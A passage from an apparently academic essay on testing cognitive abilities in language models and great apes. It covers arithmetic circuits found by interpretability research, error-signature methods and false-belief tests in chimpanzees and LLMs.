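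1. **There is separate evidence of the obstacle.** It isn't enough that the model failed. Anyone can check where the software cuts a number, and a tester can measure counting on its own.
2. **Removing the obstacle restores performance.** If the model still fails when the numbers have commas, the tokens were not the main problem.
3. **Removing it doesn't supply the answer.** A list of letter positions leaves the analogy to be solved, while a worked solution to the same problem does not.
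4. **People get the same allowance.** If a tester forgives a person's slips in a long list of moves, the model's slips deserve the same treatment.

The last condition can also work in the models' favour. Leivada and colleagues cite an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues in which people could no longer reread the sentences in a language task. Their accuracy fell, which closed the gap between them and the models. Leivada and colleagues consider this unfair to people, since models don't have to work from a fading memory. The objection is reasonable if the test is meant to measure grammar, not memory, but then it is equally reasonable to remove demands on a model that are incidental to the ability being tested.

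The excuses in this table meet the conditions to different degrees:

| Excuse | Separate evidence? | Performance restored? | Answer withheld? | Same allowance for people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The yes-or-no question hid knowledge of grammar | Yes, the models favoured "yes" | Yes for pairs, only partly for single sentences | Yes | Not fully, because people judged single sentences |
| Tokens split long numbers badly | Yes | Largely | Yes | Yes, if people also see commas |
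| Altered alphabets required counting | Yes, models of the time counted badly | Yes, with code | Probably | Yes, people could look back at the alphabet |
| The answer for 15 discs was too long | Yes | Yes, with a program | Doubtful, because the program is well known | Only if people may also give a program |

If an excuse for a failure meets only the first condition, the failure is weak evidence against the ability, but there is not yet any evidence for it. When performance also returns under the other conditions, the tester has evidence that the model had the ability.

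Explaining why a model failed despite having an ability may not help someone who has to use the model. If a bank's software sends long numbers without commas to a model that needs the commas, customers will get wrong totals even if the model can add well.

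## When a different way of solving a problem counts

Even when a model passes a well-controlled test, a critic may object that it did not solve the problem as a person would. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for treating any substantial difference from the human method as evidence that a model lacks real competence, however well it performs. Someone who has an accurate picture of how well people perform, and so avoids anthropofabulation, can still make this mistake.

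Millière and Rathkopf propose judging a process by how general and flexible it is. For example, suppose three machines can add any two whole numbers below 100. The first looks up the answer in a table of all 10,000 sums, the second carries digits as schoolchildren do, and the third uses a procedure no human has ever used, which works for numbers of any size. All three give the same answers for numbers below 100. For 250 + 250, the table has no entry, but the other two machines answer correctly. By this criterion, the machine with the unfamiliar procedure is as competent as the one that carries digits.

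Millière and Rathkopf accept the human method of solving a problem as a starting point for the search, but not as a requirement. One could object that it is the only sensible standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of a mind that thinks with language. But if the definition of adding included being made of neurons, no computer could add, and nobody would need an experiment to find that out.

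### Adding by rotation

Researchers have found an unfamiliar but general method in networks trained on modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the numbers start again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add on a "clock" with 113 hours, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of hours. It eventually got nearly all of the remaining pairs right. A network that had only memorized the training answers would have had to guess the rest, and would have got about 1 in 113 right.

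They examined the network's weights and internal activity and found that it treats numbers as rotations. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30°, so 10 is a rotation of 300° and 3 is a rotation of 90°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them using identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(300°+90°)=\cos 300°\cos 90°-\sin 300°\sin 90°=0.5\times 0-(-0.87)\times 1=0.87$$

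$$\sin(300°+90°)=\sin 300°\cos 90°+\cos 300°\sin 90°=(-0.87)\times 0+0.5\times 1=0.5$$

The angle with cosine 0.87 and sine 0.5 is 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this total. Here 1 o'clock scores 1, 2 o'clock scores 0.87, and 7 o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.

On a single circle with 113 hours, neighbouring answers are only about 3° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the next one 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by using five circles. Instead of one step, each hour moves 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps, depending on the circle. If all five count equally, the right answer still averages 1, but the next one averages about −0.39.

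Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation and confirmed that the network was using the circles. They removed the frequencies that correspond to the circles, and the network did no better than chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, it did slightly better than before.

A person would add 10 and 3 and subtract 12, whereas the network multiplies cosines. Its method still works on thousands of pairs that were absent from its training data, so the network deserves credit for competence at this task. But it has symbols for only 113 numbers and cannot use a clock with 114 hours, which is a good reason not to say that it understands addition in general.

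### When memorized answers get in the way

During its first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorized the answers. It then gradually formed the circuit (a set of connected parts that together do one job) for adding by rotation, but it still did badly on new pairs for about 8,000 more passes. Its accuracy on new pairs then rose sharply as the memorized answers faded. Training penalized large weights, and the rotations needed less weight than the memorized answers.

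Nanda and colleagues detected the circuit early by keeping only the part of the network's output that came from the five circles. This part began to improve before the network's test results did. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that "noise" from the memorized answers had been badly interfering with the general method.

A tester who examined the network after 9,000 passes would have seen it fail on new pairs and might have concluded that it had learned nothing general. That conclusion would have underestimated what the network had learned, though by less than it seems, because the circuit was still improving when the memorized answers began to fade.

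### Clocks and pizzas

Networks with perfect scores may also use different methods from each other. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two slightly different transformers to add on a clock with 59 hours. They concluded that one used the method above, which they call the Clock, and the other used a method they call the Pizza.

The Pizza method finds the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°. Doubling this gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. But 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the clock, so the point halfway between them is the centre, which has no direction. The same happens with 2 and 8, so a network with only one such circle cannot distinguish 1 + 7, which is 8, from 2 + 8, which is 10.

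A clock with 59 hours has no exact opposites, but pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite cause similar trouble. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network to one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, the Pizza network scored 91.4% and the Clock network scored 100%. The complete Pizza network also scored 100%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another, so combining the circles makes up for the errors each produces alone.

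Other researchers deny that these are two algorithms. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) re-examined Zhong's trained networks, this time studying all the neurons for one circle together, and found the Pizza pattern in the supposed Clock network as well. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks of several designs share one plan, in which each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates and the right answer is where the groups overlap. Similarly, if a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

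Part of this disagreement is about how much detail to use when describing a method. Someone adding on paper and someone using an abacus move their hands differently, but both carry tens. A critic who says a model must add "as people do" should therefore explain which features of the human method matter, and why.

A method can also look messier than it is. Researchers thought networks trained on modular multiplication used a less orderly method than those trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the method only looked messy because researchers had analysed it with mathematics suited to addition. A tool suited to multiplication showed that the network uses a simple method, converting multiplication into addition much as people once did with tables of logarithms.

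### How language models add

The networks above learned only clock arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three general language models with 6 to 8 billion weights. On the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

These models represent a number by its position on several circles and along a line. One circle repeats every 10 numbers, so it tracks the last digit, and another repeats every 2 and separates odd from even. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the models' activity with a simplified version containing only these positions, and this version preserved most of the information the models used for adding. They conclude that the models add by rotation, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they accept that rotation may be one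 of several methods the models use.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a less favourable conclusion about similar models, including one with 70 billion weights. They found that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", which they say is neither memorization nor a robust algorithm. Individual neurons apply simple rules of thumb. When Llama 3 8B calculates 226 − 68, for example, one neuron makes answers between 150 and 180 more likely. No single neuron picks out 158, but many each make it slightly more likely. When the researchers switched off all the neurons that applied one kind of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less.

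The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be responding to a number's position on the circle that separates odd from even. Rules of thumb can also combine to give an exact answer. If one rule narrows a sum to between 150 and 159 and another narrows it to numbers ending in 8, the sum must be 158. If a set of such rules covered every sum in some range, it would be a general method for that range.

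In the models Nikankin and colleagues studied, the patchwork of rules worked better on some problems than on others. The problems Llama 3 8B got wrong had more relevant rules, on average, than those it got right, but the rules gave the correct answer slightly less total support. These models therefore had a real but uneven competence at short sums, and nothing in the rules suggests that it would extend to forty-digit sums.

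Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found better evidence of flexibility. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When Feucht and colleagues copied the model's activity from a question about months into an unrelated sum, it usually gave the total from the months question, such as 14, or occasionally 114. This suggests that the model had calculated the total, because a table of facts about months would not contain 14.

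The model answered 82% of the questions about months correctly when the offset was at most 12, and most of its mistakes were on questions where the answer ran past December. It also failed on longer offsets, such as twenty months after October, but copying its internal activity into an addition problem showed that it had often reached the correct total of 30 (10 for October plus 20) and then failed to convert it to a month.

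These are all fairly small open models that had to answer without writing out steps, so larger models, or models that show their working, may add differently. The patchwork may also come from the models' training data. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) suggests that ordinary training text never forces a model to carry systematically. A small network trained on multiplication learned to represent the carry explicitly when the format put a space before each digit of the answer.

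### Features that a model has but does not use

Looking inside a model can also lead to over-attribution. Llama 3.1 8B represents the months in a circle, but it doesn't count round the circle to find the month six months after August. Feucht and colleagues found that where the model produces its answer, the circle appears only in layers 22 to 25, after the answer has begun to form in layer 18. A researcher who stopped after finding the circle would have wrongly credited the model with a humanlike method, counting round the months as a person might on a calendar.

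Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can project human ideas onto a network in this way, because they may detect a feature that contributes little to what the network does. The best protection is to change the feature and see whether the answers change as predicted. Such tests can also be hard to interpret. Feucht and colleagues had to make the number features ten times their usual size to steer the model's answers, and they acknowledge that these features alone may not fully control them.

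What researchers find also depends on the categories they choose. Nikankin and colleagues looked for rules that people could recognize, and they note that models may use others. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) adds that two models can represent numbers in similar ways and still differ fundamentally in how those representations function.

### Reading a method from its mistakes

Researchers can learn about a subject's method from its behaviour, even though they usually can't inspect the weights of commercial models and can't trace a chimpanzee's reasoning neuron by neuron. In 2022 the psychologist Alex Taylor and colleagues proposed "signature testing", in which researchers look for characteristic errors and biases instead of only checking whether the subject succeeds. A tester who saw only a network's answers could tell that it used the Pizza method with one circle, because it would fail on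 opposite numbers.

Long sums can also produce a characteristic pattern of errors. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an account by Wen and colleagues in which a model adding ten-digit numbers has a noisy internal signal for the carry. The noise sometimes pushes the signal across the boundary between two digits, so wrong digits tend to be off by one. Such a model should have particular trouble with 249,999 + 350,000, because the last five digits add up to 99,999, just short of a carry. It might begin the answer with 6 instead of 5. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) likewise reports that errors were common where a model's internal state lay between the regions for two digits.

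R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues used a similar approach in *Embers of Autoregression*, first released in 2023. They reasoned that a model trained to predict text should make more mistakes when the correct answer is unlikely text. One task was to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Someone applying the cipher letter by letter would do equally well on both, so GPT-4 must have been relying partly on what sentences usually say.

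The same group tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 2024. It did much better, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the answer was likely text. Neither result shows how strong this bias is in today's models, but a tester can measure it by comparing their accuracy on likely and unlikely messages in the same cipher.

Different errors are usually better evidence than shared errors about whether a model solves a problem the way people do. If people and a model make different mistakes under the same conditions, they are probably not using the same process in the same way. Shared mistakes could mean that the model uses the human process, but it may also have learned the mistakes from human text.

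### Rules that the designers did not intend

Testers can also ask a model for its method, as Beger and colleagues did with the coloured grids. Their puzzles came from ConceptARC, a collection in which each puzzle is about a basic concept such as inside and outside. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* reports that the models stated the intended rule for about 70% of their correct grids, compared with about 90% for people. When the puzzles were presented as pictures, the models sometimes gave the right rule but the wrong grid.

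On one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Claude gave a rule much like the one people gave. o3's rule did not fit the examples but happened to give the right grid. Gemini's rule, which was about the digits that stood for colours, fit the examples, but its grid was wrong.

A rule that contradicts the examples, as o3's did, is a mistake even if it leads to the right grid. It is less clear whether a rule that fits all the examples shows a failure of understanding just because the designers had another one in mind. Suppose they meant "keep the largest object" and a model kept the colour that covered the most squares. If every object in the examples has its own colour, both rules fit, and the solver can't tell from the puzzle which one the designers meant.

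The tester can tell the rules apart with a grid that has one blue object of eight squares and two red objects of five squares each. The intended rule keeps the blue object and the model's rule keeps the red ones. If the model keeps the red ones, it has missed the designers' concept, but its own rule may be just as general.

A rule based on the digits is worse. If the tester relabels the colours so that red is 7 instead of 2, the puzzle stays the same but the rule may give a different answer. The model would then fail for a reason unrelated to the puzzle. That failure would show a lack of understanding, and a critic could point to it without requiring the model to think like a person.

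### Why the method still matters

Someone who rejects mechanistic chauvinism can still consider how a model works. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, give the example of a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient. The model has scored 95% on a diagnosis test, but it may have relied on shortcuts that fail on unusual cases. The doctor could check how well it did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which is what she wants to find out.

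Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she can trust the model on a new case only if something inside it carries over from the old cases to the new one. If she knew it was tracking the causes of disease, she could expect it to succeed where those causes are the same, but if she knew it was matching typical phrases in patients' notes, she could expect it to fail when a patient described the symptoms unusually. The best reason to care about mechanism is that knowing it can help us predict where a model will stop succeeding, which we can't do from a score alone.

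We can often make such predictions about people from their behaviour. A doctor who explains a disease well can usually diagnose it too. Queloz and Beckmann argue that these abilities go together less reliably in language models, whose answers come from many mechanisms working in parallel, some sound and some not. They compare a model to a jury that has to deliver one verdict even though some members are expert and others foolish, and whose members change every day and leave notes for the next group.

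They therefore say that a model understands something when it has a sound circuit for it, it uses that circuit reliably in the right cases, and the circuit controls its answer. Nanda's network had most of a sound circuit after 9,000 training passes, but the circuit came to control the answers only later, by the end of training.

Doctors can't inspect circuits, and researchers have so far fully explained only very small networks. For now, a user usually has to infer the mechanism from tests designed to expose shortcuts. But this practical limit doesn't support the idea that a sound mechanism has to be a human one.

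### What training on the next token rules out

Some critics think they already know enough about the mechanism, because developers train language models to predict the next token. They argue that training with such a simple goal could never produce thought.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply with a deliberately silly comparison. Someone could call humans "just next-child producers" because evolution favours organisms that leave more descendants, but nobody concludes from this that humans can't think. A simple goal can produce a complicated system if complicated abilities help to achieve it.

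Hussain and colleagues admit that evolution and training differ in important ways. For example, our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than the text that models learn from. But people wrote most of that text for reasons, and a model that represented those reasons could predict the text better. Some prominent theories also hold that the human brain works largely by prediction, so a critic who thinks that prediction excludes thought may have to deny that people think.

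The network with the 113-hour clock is direct evidence against the critic's inference. Its goal and training data stayed the same throughout, yet it first memorized answers and later learned to add by rotation. So the training goal did not determine which mechanism the network used. A training goal may still affect a model's behavior, as with GPT-4's bias towards likely sentences, and a tester should look for such effects.

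Developers no longer train models only to predict text. They usually train them further on human feedback and on problems whose answers a program can check. In 2025, Hussain and colleagues noted that the original prediction training still used most of the data and computation.

Another version of the argument is that a model is "just a machine" and only humans can think. If thinking is human by definition, this is true but uninformative. Hussain and colleagues point out that scientists once attributed emotion and self-awareness only to humans, and later found it useful to study them in other animals.

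These replies defeat the claim that the training goal or the hardware rules out thought, but they don't show that any model thinks. Hussain and colleagues don't claim that any model does, and they set aside more substantial objections, such as Searle's. Some critics say that models merely reproduce what they have memorized. Hussain and colleagues answer that people also use memory on tests of reasoning. For example, an adult who answers 7 + 5 from memory can still add.

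## Theory of mind in chimpanzees and language models

In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff published "Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?" A theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah films of a person with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach, and then gave her photographs to choose from. Sarah usually chose the one that showed a solution, so Premack and Woodruff concluded that she had recognized what the person wanted.

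Sarah could also have succeeded by choosing the picture that went with the film, without thinking about anybody's wants. Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli later developed the most general version of this objection, arguing that apes read behaviour rather than minds. On this account, an ape notices postures, faces and lines of gaze, and expects whatever usually follows them. Buckner points out that Penn and Povinelli don't consider this a simple ability, since the ape has to group very different scenes into abstract classes such as "threatening posture". The question for each later experiment is whether an ape that only read behaviour would have done the same.

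### Begging and competing for food

Chimpanzees beg from people by holding out a hand. In 1996 Povinelli and Timothy Eddy let young chimpanzees beg from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. They chose correctly when one person faced them and the other had turned away. But when one person had a bucket over her head and the other held a bucket beside hers, the chimpanzees begged from both about equally often. They seemed to follow a rule about which way a body faces, as the behaviour-reading account predicts.

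Brian Hare and colleagues suspected that begging was the wrong task, because chimpanzees are more used to competing for food than to receiving it from a helpful partner. In 2000 they put a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. The low-ranking animal could see both pieces, but a barrier hid one of them from the dominant animal. Low-ranking chimpanzees went for the hidden piece more often, but showed no such preference when the barrier was transparent. The researchers also gave the low-ranking animal a head start, so that it had to choose before seeing where its rival was going.

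The begging tests had therefore underestimated chimpanzees. However, a chimpanzee could make the same choices without representing what a dominant animal sees, by avoiding any food in that animal's clear line of sight.

*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a person who had been giving chimpanzees food stood up and turned towards a second bucket of food. The chimpanzees usually rushed to that bucket ahead of him. If a walkie-talkie had just sounded in the same direction, they stayed where they were for longer, as if they expected him to answer it. His movement was the same in both cases, so it alone can't explain the difference. A chimpanzee that only read behaviour would need a further rule, such as "people go towards sudden noises".

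### Where the actor last saw it

Predicting what someone with a false belief will do is a harder test, because the action doesn't fit the facts. In the early 1980s, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children about a boy named Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate to another cupboard while he is out, and asked where Maxi would look for it. According to *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026), none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original cupboard, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds.

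Apes repeatedly failed nonverbal versions of this test. Then Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, showed apes films and measured where they looked. In one film, a man in a King Kong suit hides in one of two haystacks while an actor watches. The actor leaves, and King Kong runs away. The actor then comes back with a stick and walks down the middle. The researchers recorded which haystack each ape looked at first. In another film, King Kong hides a stone under one of two boxes.

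King Kong always changes hiding places once before he leaves. In half the films the actor sees the change, so he should search the second place, and in the other half he misses it, so he should search the first. An ape that always looked at the last hiding place, or always at the first, would be right only half the time. Krupenye and colleagues also checked for the kind of cue that had helped Clever Hans. They showed only the actor's final approach to 12 people, who could not tell which side he would choose.

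| Film | Looked first where the actor should search | Looked first at the other place | Looked at neither | Chance of so uneven a split by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haystacks | 20 | 10 | 10 | About 10% |
| Boxes | 17 | 5 | 8 | About 2% |
| Haystacks again, same apes | 19 | 12 | 9 | About 28% |

All three splits are in the predicted direction, but only the one for the boxes is convincing alone. The apes also did better than chance when Krupenye and colleagues combined the two haystack runs. When the researchers swapped the roles so that King Kong searched, 28 of 41 apes looked at neither haystack, apparently because they kept watching him.

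Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Eye tracking uncovered great apes' ability to anticipate* (2017), ask why apes passed this test after failing others. Apes had lost interest in films made for human infants, so the researchers included fights in the new ones, because fights had held apes' attention in an earlier memory study. The apes also didn't have to act on their prediction, and the hidden object had left the scene, so they couldn't be distracted by its real location. These differences are plausible auxiliary factors. But apes had not yet passed a test that required an active choice based on a false belief, so they might have had a weaker kind of understanding that shows only in where they look. Soon afterwards, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017), reported that apes as a group could distinguish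 true from false beliefs while interacting with a person.

The eye-tracking test did not rule out the behaviour-reading account, because the simple rule that people look for things where they last saw them fits every version of the films. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested an even simpler explanation, that the films had influenced the apes' attention and memory in ways unrelated to the actor's mind. In *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017) tested this explanation with an inanimate version of the films, and their results counted against it.

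### A barrier the apes had looked through

In 1998 Heyes proposed an experiment, now known as the goggles test, to separate mind-reading from behaviour-reading. The animal first tries on goggles that it can or can't see through, and then meets somebody else wearing a pair that looks the same. The other's behaviour doesn't reveal whether they can see, so the animal has to rely on its own experience.

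In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues used a cloth barrier instead of goggles. Of 47 apes, 23 learned at close range that the barrier was opaque and 24 learned that they could see through it. The two kinds of barrier looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched the same film, in which the actor hides behind the barrier while King Kong moves the object to another box and then takes the object away. Only the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque should expect the actor to search the original box.

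Thirteen apes in the opaque group and 17 in the see-through group looked at either box while the actor was reaching. The opaque group spent more of their looking time on the original box than chance would predict (p = 0.019), while the see-through group had no clear preference, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.033). But the groups did not differ significantly in where they looked first (p = 0.46), which had been the main measure in 2016. Using two measures gives researchers two chances to get a positive result by luck. Kano and colleagues reply that looking time has also been the more consistent measure in studies of people.

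The human studies also have problems. When other researchers repeated the infant test that had inspired these films, infants and even adults generally did not look where expected in the version where the actor does not see the move. Adults understand false beliefs, so failing to look at the right place is weak evidence that an ape or a human lacks a theory of mind.

The rule "people look for things where they last saw them" can't explain the barrier result by itself, because every ape saw the same film. A defender of the rule has to add that the apes learned whether the barrier blocks a line of sight and then applied a rule about people behind such barriers. Kano and colleagues accept that this amended explanation remains possible, so their result rules out only the original rule.

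The apes may also have tracked something less than a belief. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill describe a "minimal" system that records where someone last encountered an object and predicts that they will return there. It can anticipate where Maxi will look, but it can't represent a mistake about identity, such as Lois Lane's belief that Clark Kent and Superman are two people. Kano and colleagues recommend testing apes on mistakes of that kind.

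### Could any behavioural test decide?

Some philosophers and psychologists argue that the amended rule is no accident and that a sceptic will always be able to find one. Nobody perceives a mental state directly, so even a mind-reader has to start from visible cues:

- Mind-reader: visible cues → what the other sees or believes → expected action
- Behaviour-reader: visible cues → expected action

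A behaviour-reader could connect the same cues to the same action as a mind-reader, without inferring a mental state. The philosopher Robert Lurz calls this the "logical problem". If it can't be solved, no experiment on behaviour could favour either explanation.

The argument shows that a matching rule always exists, but not that the rule is equally probable. Someone who held only the original rule would not have expected the two groups in the barrier experiment to differ. Adding a clause to the rule after each result makes it fit the evidence, but doesn't mean that it predicted the evidence.

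Mind-readers and behaviour-readers should also learn differently. Suppose an ape can use six signs that a rival can't see something to make four decisions, such as whether to steal or to hide. A behaviour-reader needs 6 × 4 = 24 connections, one from each sign to each decision. A mind-reader needs only 10, with six linking the signs to the judgement that the rival can't see and four linking that judgement to the decisions. If the ape then learns a seventh sign, such as a new kind of barrier, a mind-reader should adjust all four decisions at once, while a behaviour-reader would have to learn each separately. This testable prediction extends Sober's suggestion about the noisy box.

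A sceptic can say that the middle step represents "has a clear line of sight" rather than "sees", but experimenters can distinguish between these too. A person looking into a mirror can see a chimpanzee that she isn't facing, and Lurz and colleagues found that chimpanzees gesture to people in mirrors. Kano and colleagues cite this as evidence against the line-of-sight account. The sceptic could extend "line of sight" to include reflections, but each such extension makes the middle step more like seeing.

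### Stories with the endings left out

A language model can take Maxi's test in its original form, because the test is a story followed by a question. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave such stories to OpenAI's models. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-3.5 solved 93% of them, about as many as nine-year-olds do.

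Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, then made small changes to the stories. In one of the originals, somebody finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it contained chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) mentions that a model trained on text has never seen a transparent bag, which might excuse the mistake. That wouldn't excuse the model's failure on another version, in which a friend has told her that the bag contains popcorn and she believes the friend. This second failure suggests that the model was giving the answer that such stories usually call for.

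Kosinski published a stricter test in 2024. A research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that models could not have memorized them. Each task had a story in which a character holds a false belief, three similar stories in which the belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model solved a task only if it got all eight stories right. The GPT-3.5 model now solved 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, roughly the level of six-year-olds. If a model's mistakes were independent, it would need to get about 96% of the individual stories right to solve 75% of the tasks. The comparison with children is loose, since their figure came from earlier studies that used other tests.

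Also in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on several tests of social understanding. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but badly on faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing it. Meta's Llama 2 did better than people on faux pas. Further tests suggested that these faux pas scores underrated GPT-4 and overrated Llama 2. GPT-4 had avoided saying what the speaker knew, but it did well when asked which possibility was more likely. Llama 2 seemed to assume that speakers were ignorant whether or not the story suggested it.

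### What the word "thinks" does

OpenAI's models were closed, so outsiders could not check whether the stories had been in their training data. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, instead tested 41 models whose weights anyone can download. They used 12 stories in 16 versions each, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two places as endings. Both places appear equally often, and the character sees the object being moved in half the versions. People got 82.7% right, the best model 74.5%, and the average model 56.4%. Guessing would get 50%. Only 14 of the 41 models gave probabilities that reliably depended on whether the character had seen the move. Larger models did better, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, but the sample excluded the leading commercial models.

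Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same 192 passages to 17 open models and compared two endings: "Alex thinks the book is in the…" and "Alex goes to get the book from the…". They reported detailed accuracies for OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, after its training on text prediction and before any further training. Since there are only two possible answers, those accuracies show how often each model chose the object's original place:

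| Model and ending | Character missed the move | Character saw the move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion weights, "thinks" | 94% | 81% | 13 points |
| 13 billion weights, "goes to get" | 54% | 10% | 44 points |
| 32 billion weights, "thinks" | 98% | 65% | 33 points |
| 32 billion weights, "goes to get" | 83% | 25% | 58 points |

The object's original place is the right answer only when the character didn't see it move. A tester who used only false-belief stories ending in "thinks" would have scored the smaller model at 94% and missed that it usually gave the same answer when the character knew about the move. When the stories ended in "goes to get", the model's score on false beliefs fell to 54%, but its answers depended much more on what the character had seen.

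Kouwenhoven and colleagues then measured how the word "thinks" changed the internal activity of another OLMo 2 model. Adding that change to stories without the word made the model choose the original place more often, and subtracting it made the model choose that place less often. This is causal evidence that the word itself pushes the model towards the false-belief answer.

People make this mistake too. We tend to say "Alex thinks it's in the box" rather than "Alex knows" when we doubt that it's there. Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" shifted people's answers towards the original place about as much as it shifted the typical model's. What the character had seen affected people's answers more than those of any model tested. Adults also make the opposite mistake. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who knew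 where an object really was overestimated the chance that a mistaken character would look there.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions reduced the effect of "thinks", while training them to reason increased it. But they measured the probability of the next word, so the reasoning models could not write out their reasoning first. Their result may therefore be weak evidence of how such models answer in ordinary use.

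### Playing against an opponent

In story-based tests, a model predicts what a character will do, but people mostly use theory of mind to decide what to do themselves. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 251 people and 2,099 runs of language models play games against computer opponents. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the employee's choices over 150 rounds and anticipated how the employee would respond.

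People earned an average of 0.545 per round and GPT-5, a model from 2025, earned 0.533, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4.1 earned 0.371 and shirked 95% of the time. When the researchers first asked it to predict the employer's move and then used the prediction to select the best reply, its average rose to 0.556. This could mean GPT-4.1 had an ability it wasn't using, but the new procedure also took over part of the decision. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much more under the same procedure even though its predictions were worse than guessing, so higher earnings don't always mean better predictions.

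The other game was rock-paper-scissors, with letters replacing the usual names because models have habits in the ordinary version. Its three opponents reasoned to different depths. A player facing the deepest has to think something like "she expects me to expect rock". GPT-5 outscored people against all three, and it did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. However, people had three seconds per move and had to remember the earlier rounds, whereas GPT-5 received a written record of them and could reason before answering. The comparison doesn't show how people would do with a record and more time.

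The form of the games is new enough that remembered stories are of little use, but the games don't rule out behaviour-reading. The opponents were programs without beliefs, and a player could beat them by working out how their moves depended on earlier ones. Sohail and colleagues fitted several formulas to the choices in the inspection game. The formula that best fitted both people and GPT-5 assumes that the player anticipates how the opponent will react to the player's own moves. But it predicted that GPT-5 would change its choice in 43% of rounds, and GPT-5 did so in 53%. As with Centaur, a formula that predicts choices fairly well may still not describe how the player made them.

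### Subjects that have read about Maxi

Researchers have made many of the same moves in both disputes:

| Move | Apes | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a success by a narrower rule | People search where they last saw the object | Characters in such stories are usually mistaken |
| Change a detail so that the rule fails | A barrier that only some apes had seen through | A transparent bag |
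| Blame a failure on an obstacle | Apes were bored by films made for infants | GPT-4 wouldn't commit itself |

The narrower rule is more plausible for a model than for an ape. No ape had watched anyone use the new barrier, so the ape's rule had to come from more general experience. A model was probably trained on many versions of Maxi's story, along with explanations of the answer. Kouwenhoven and colleagues checked that their 192 passages were absent from OLMo 2's training data, but the plot is still familiar, so a tester has to change the events of the story, as Ullman did.

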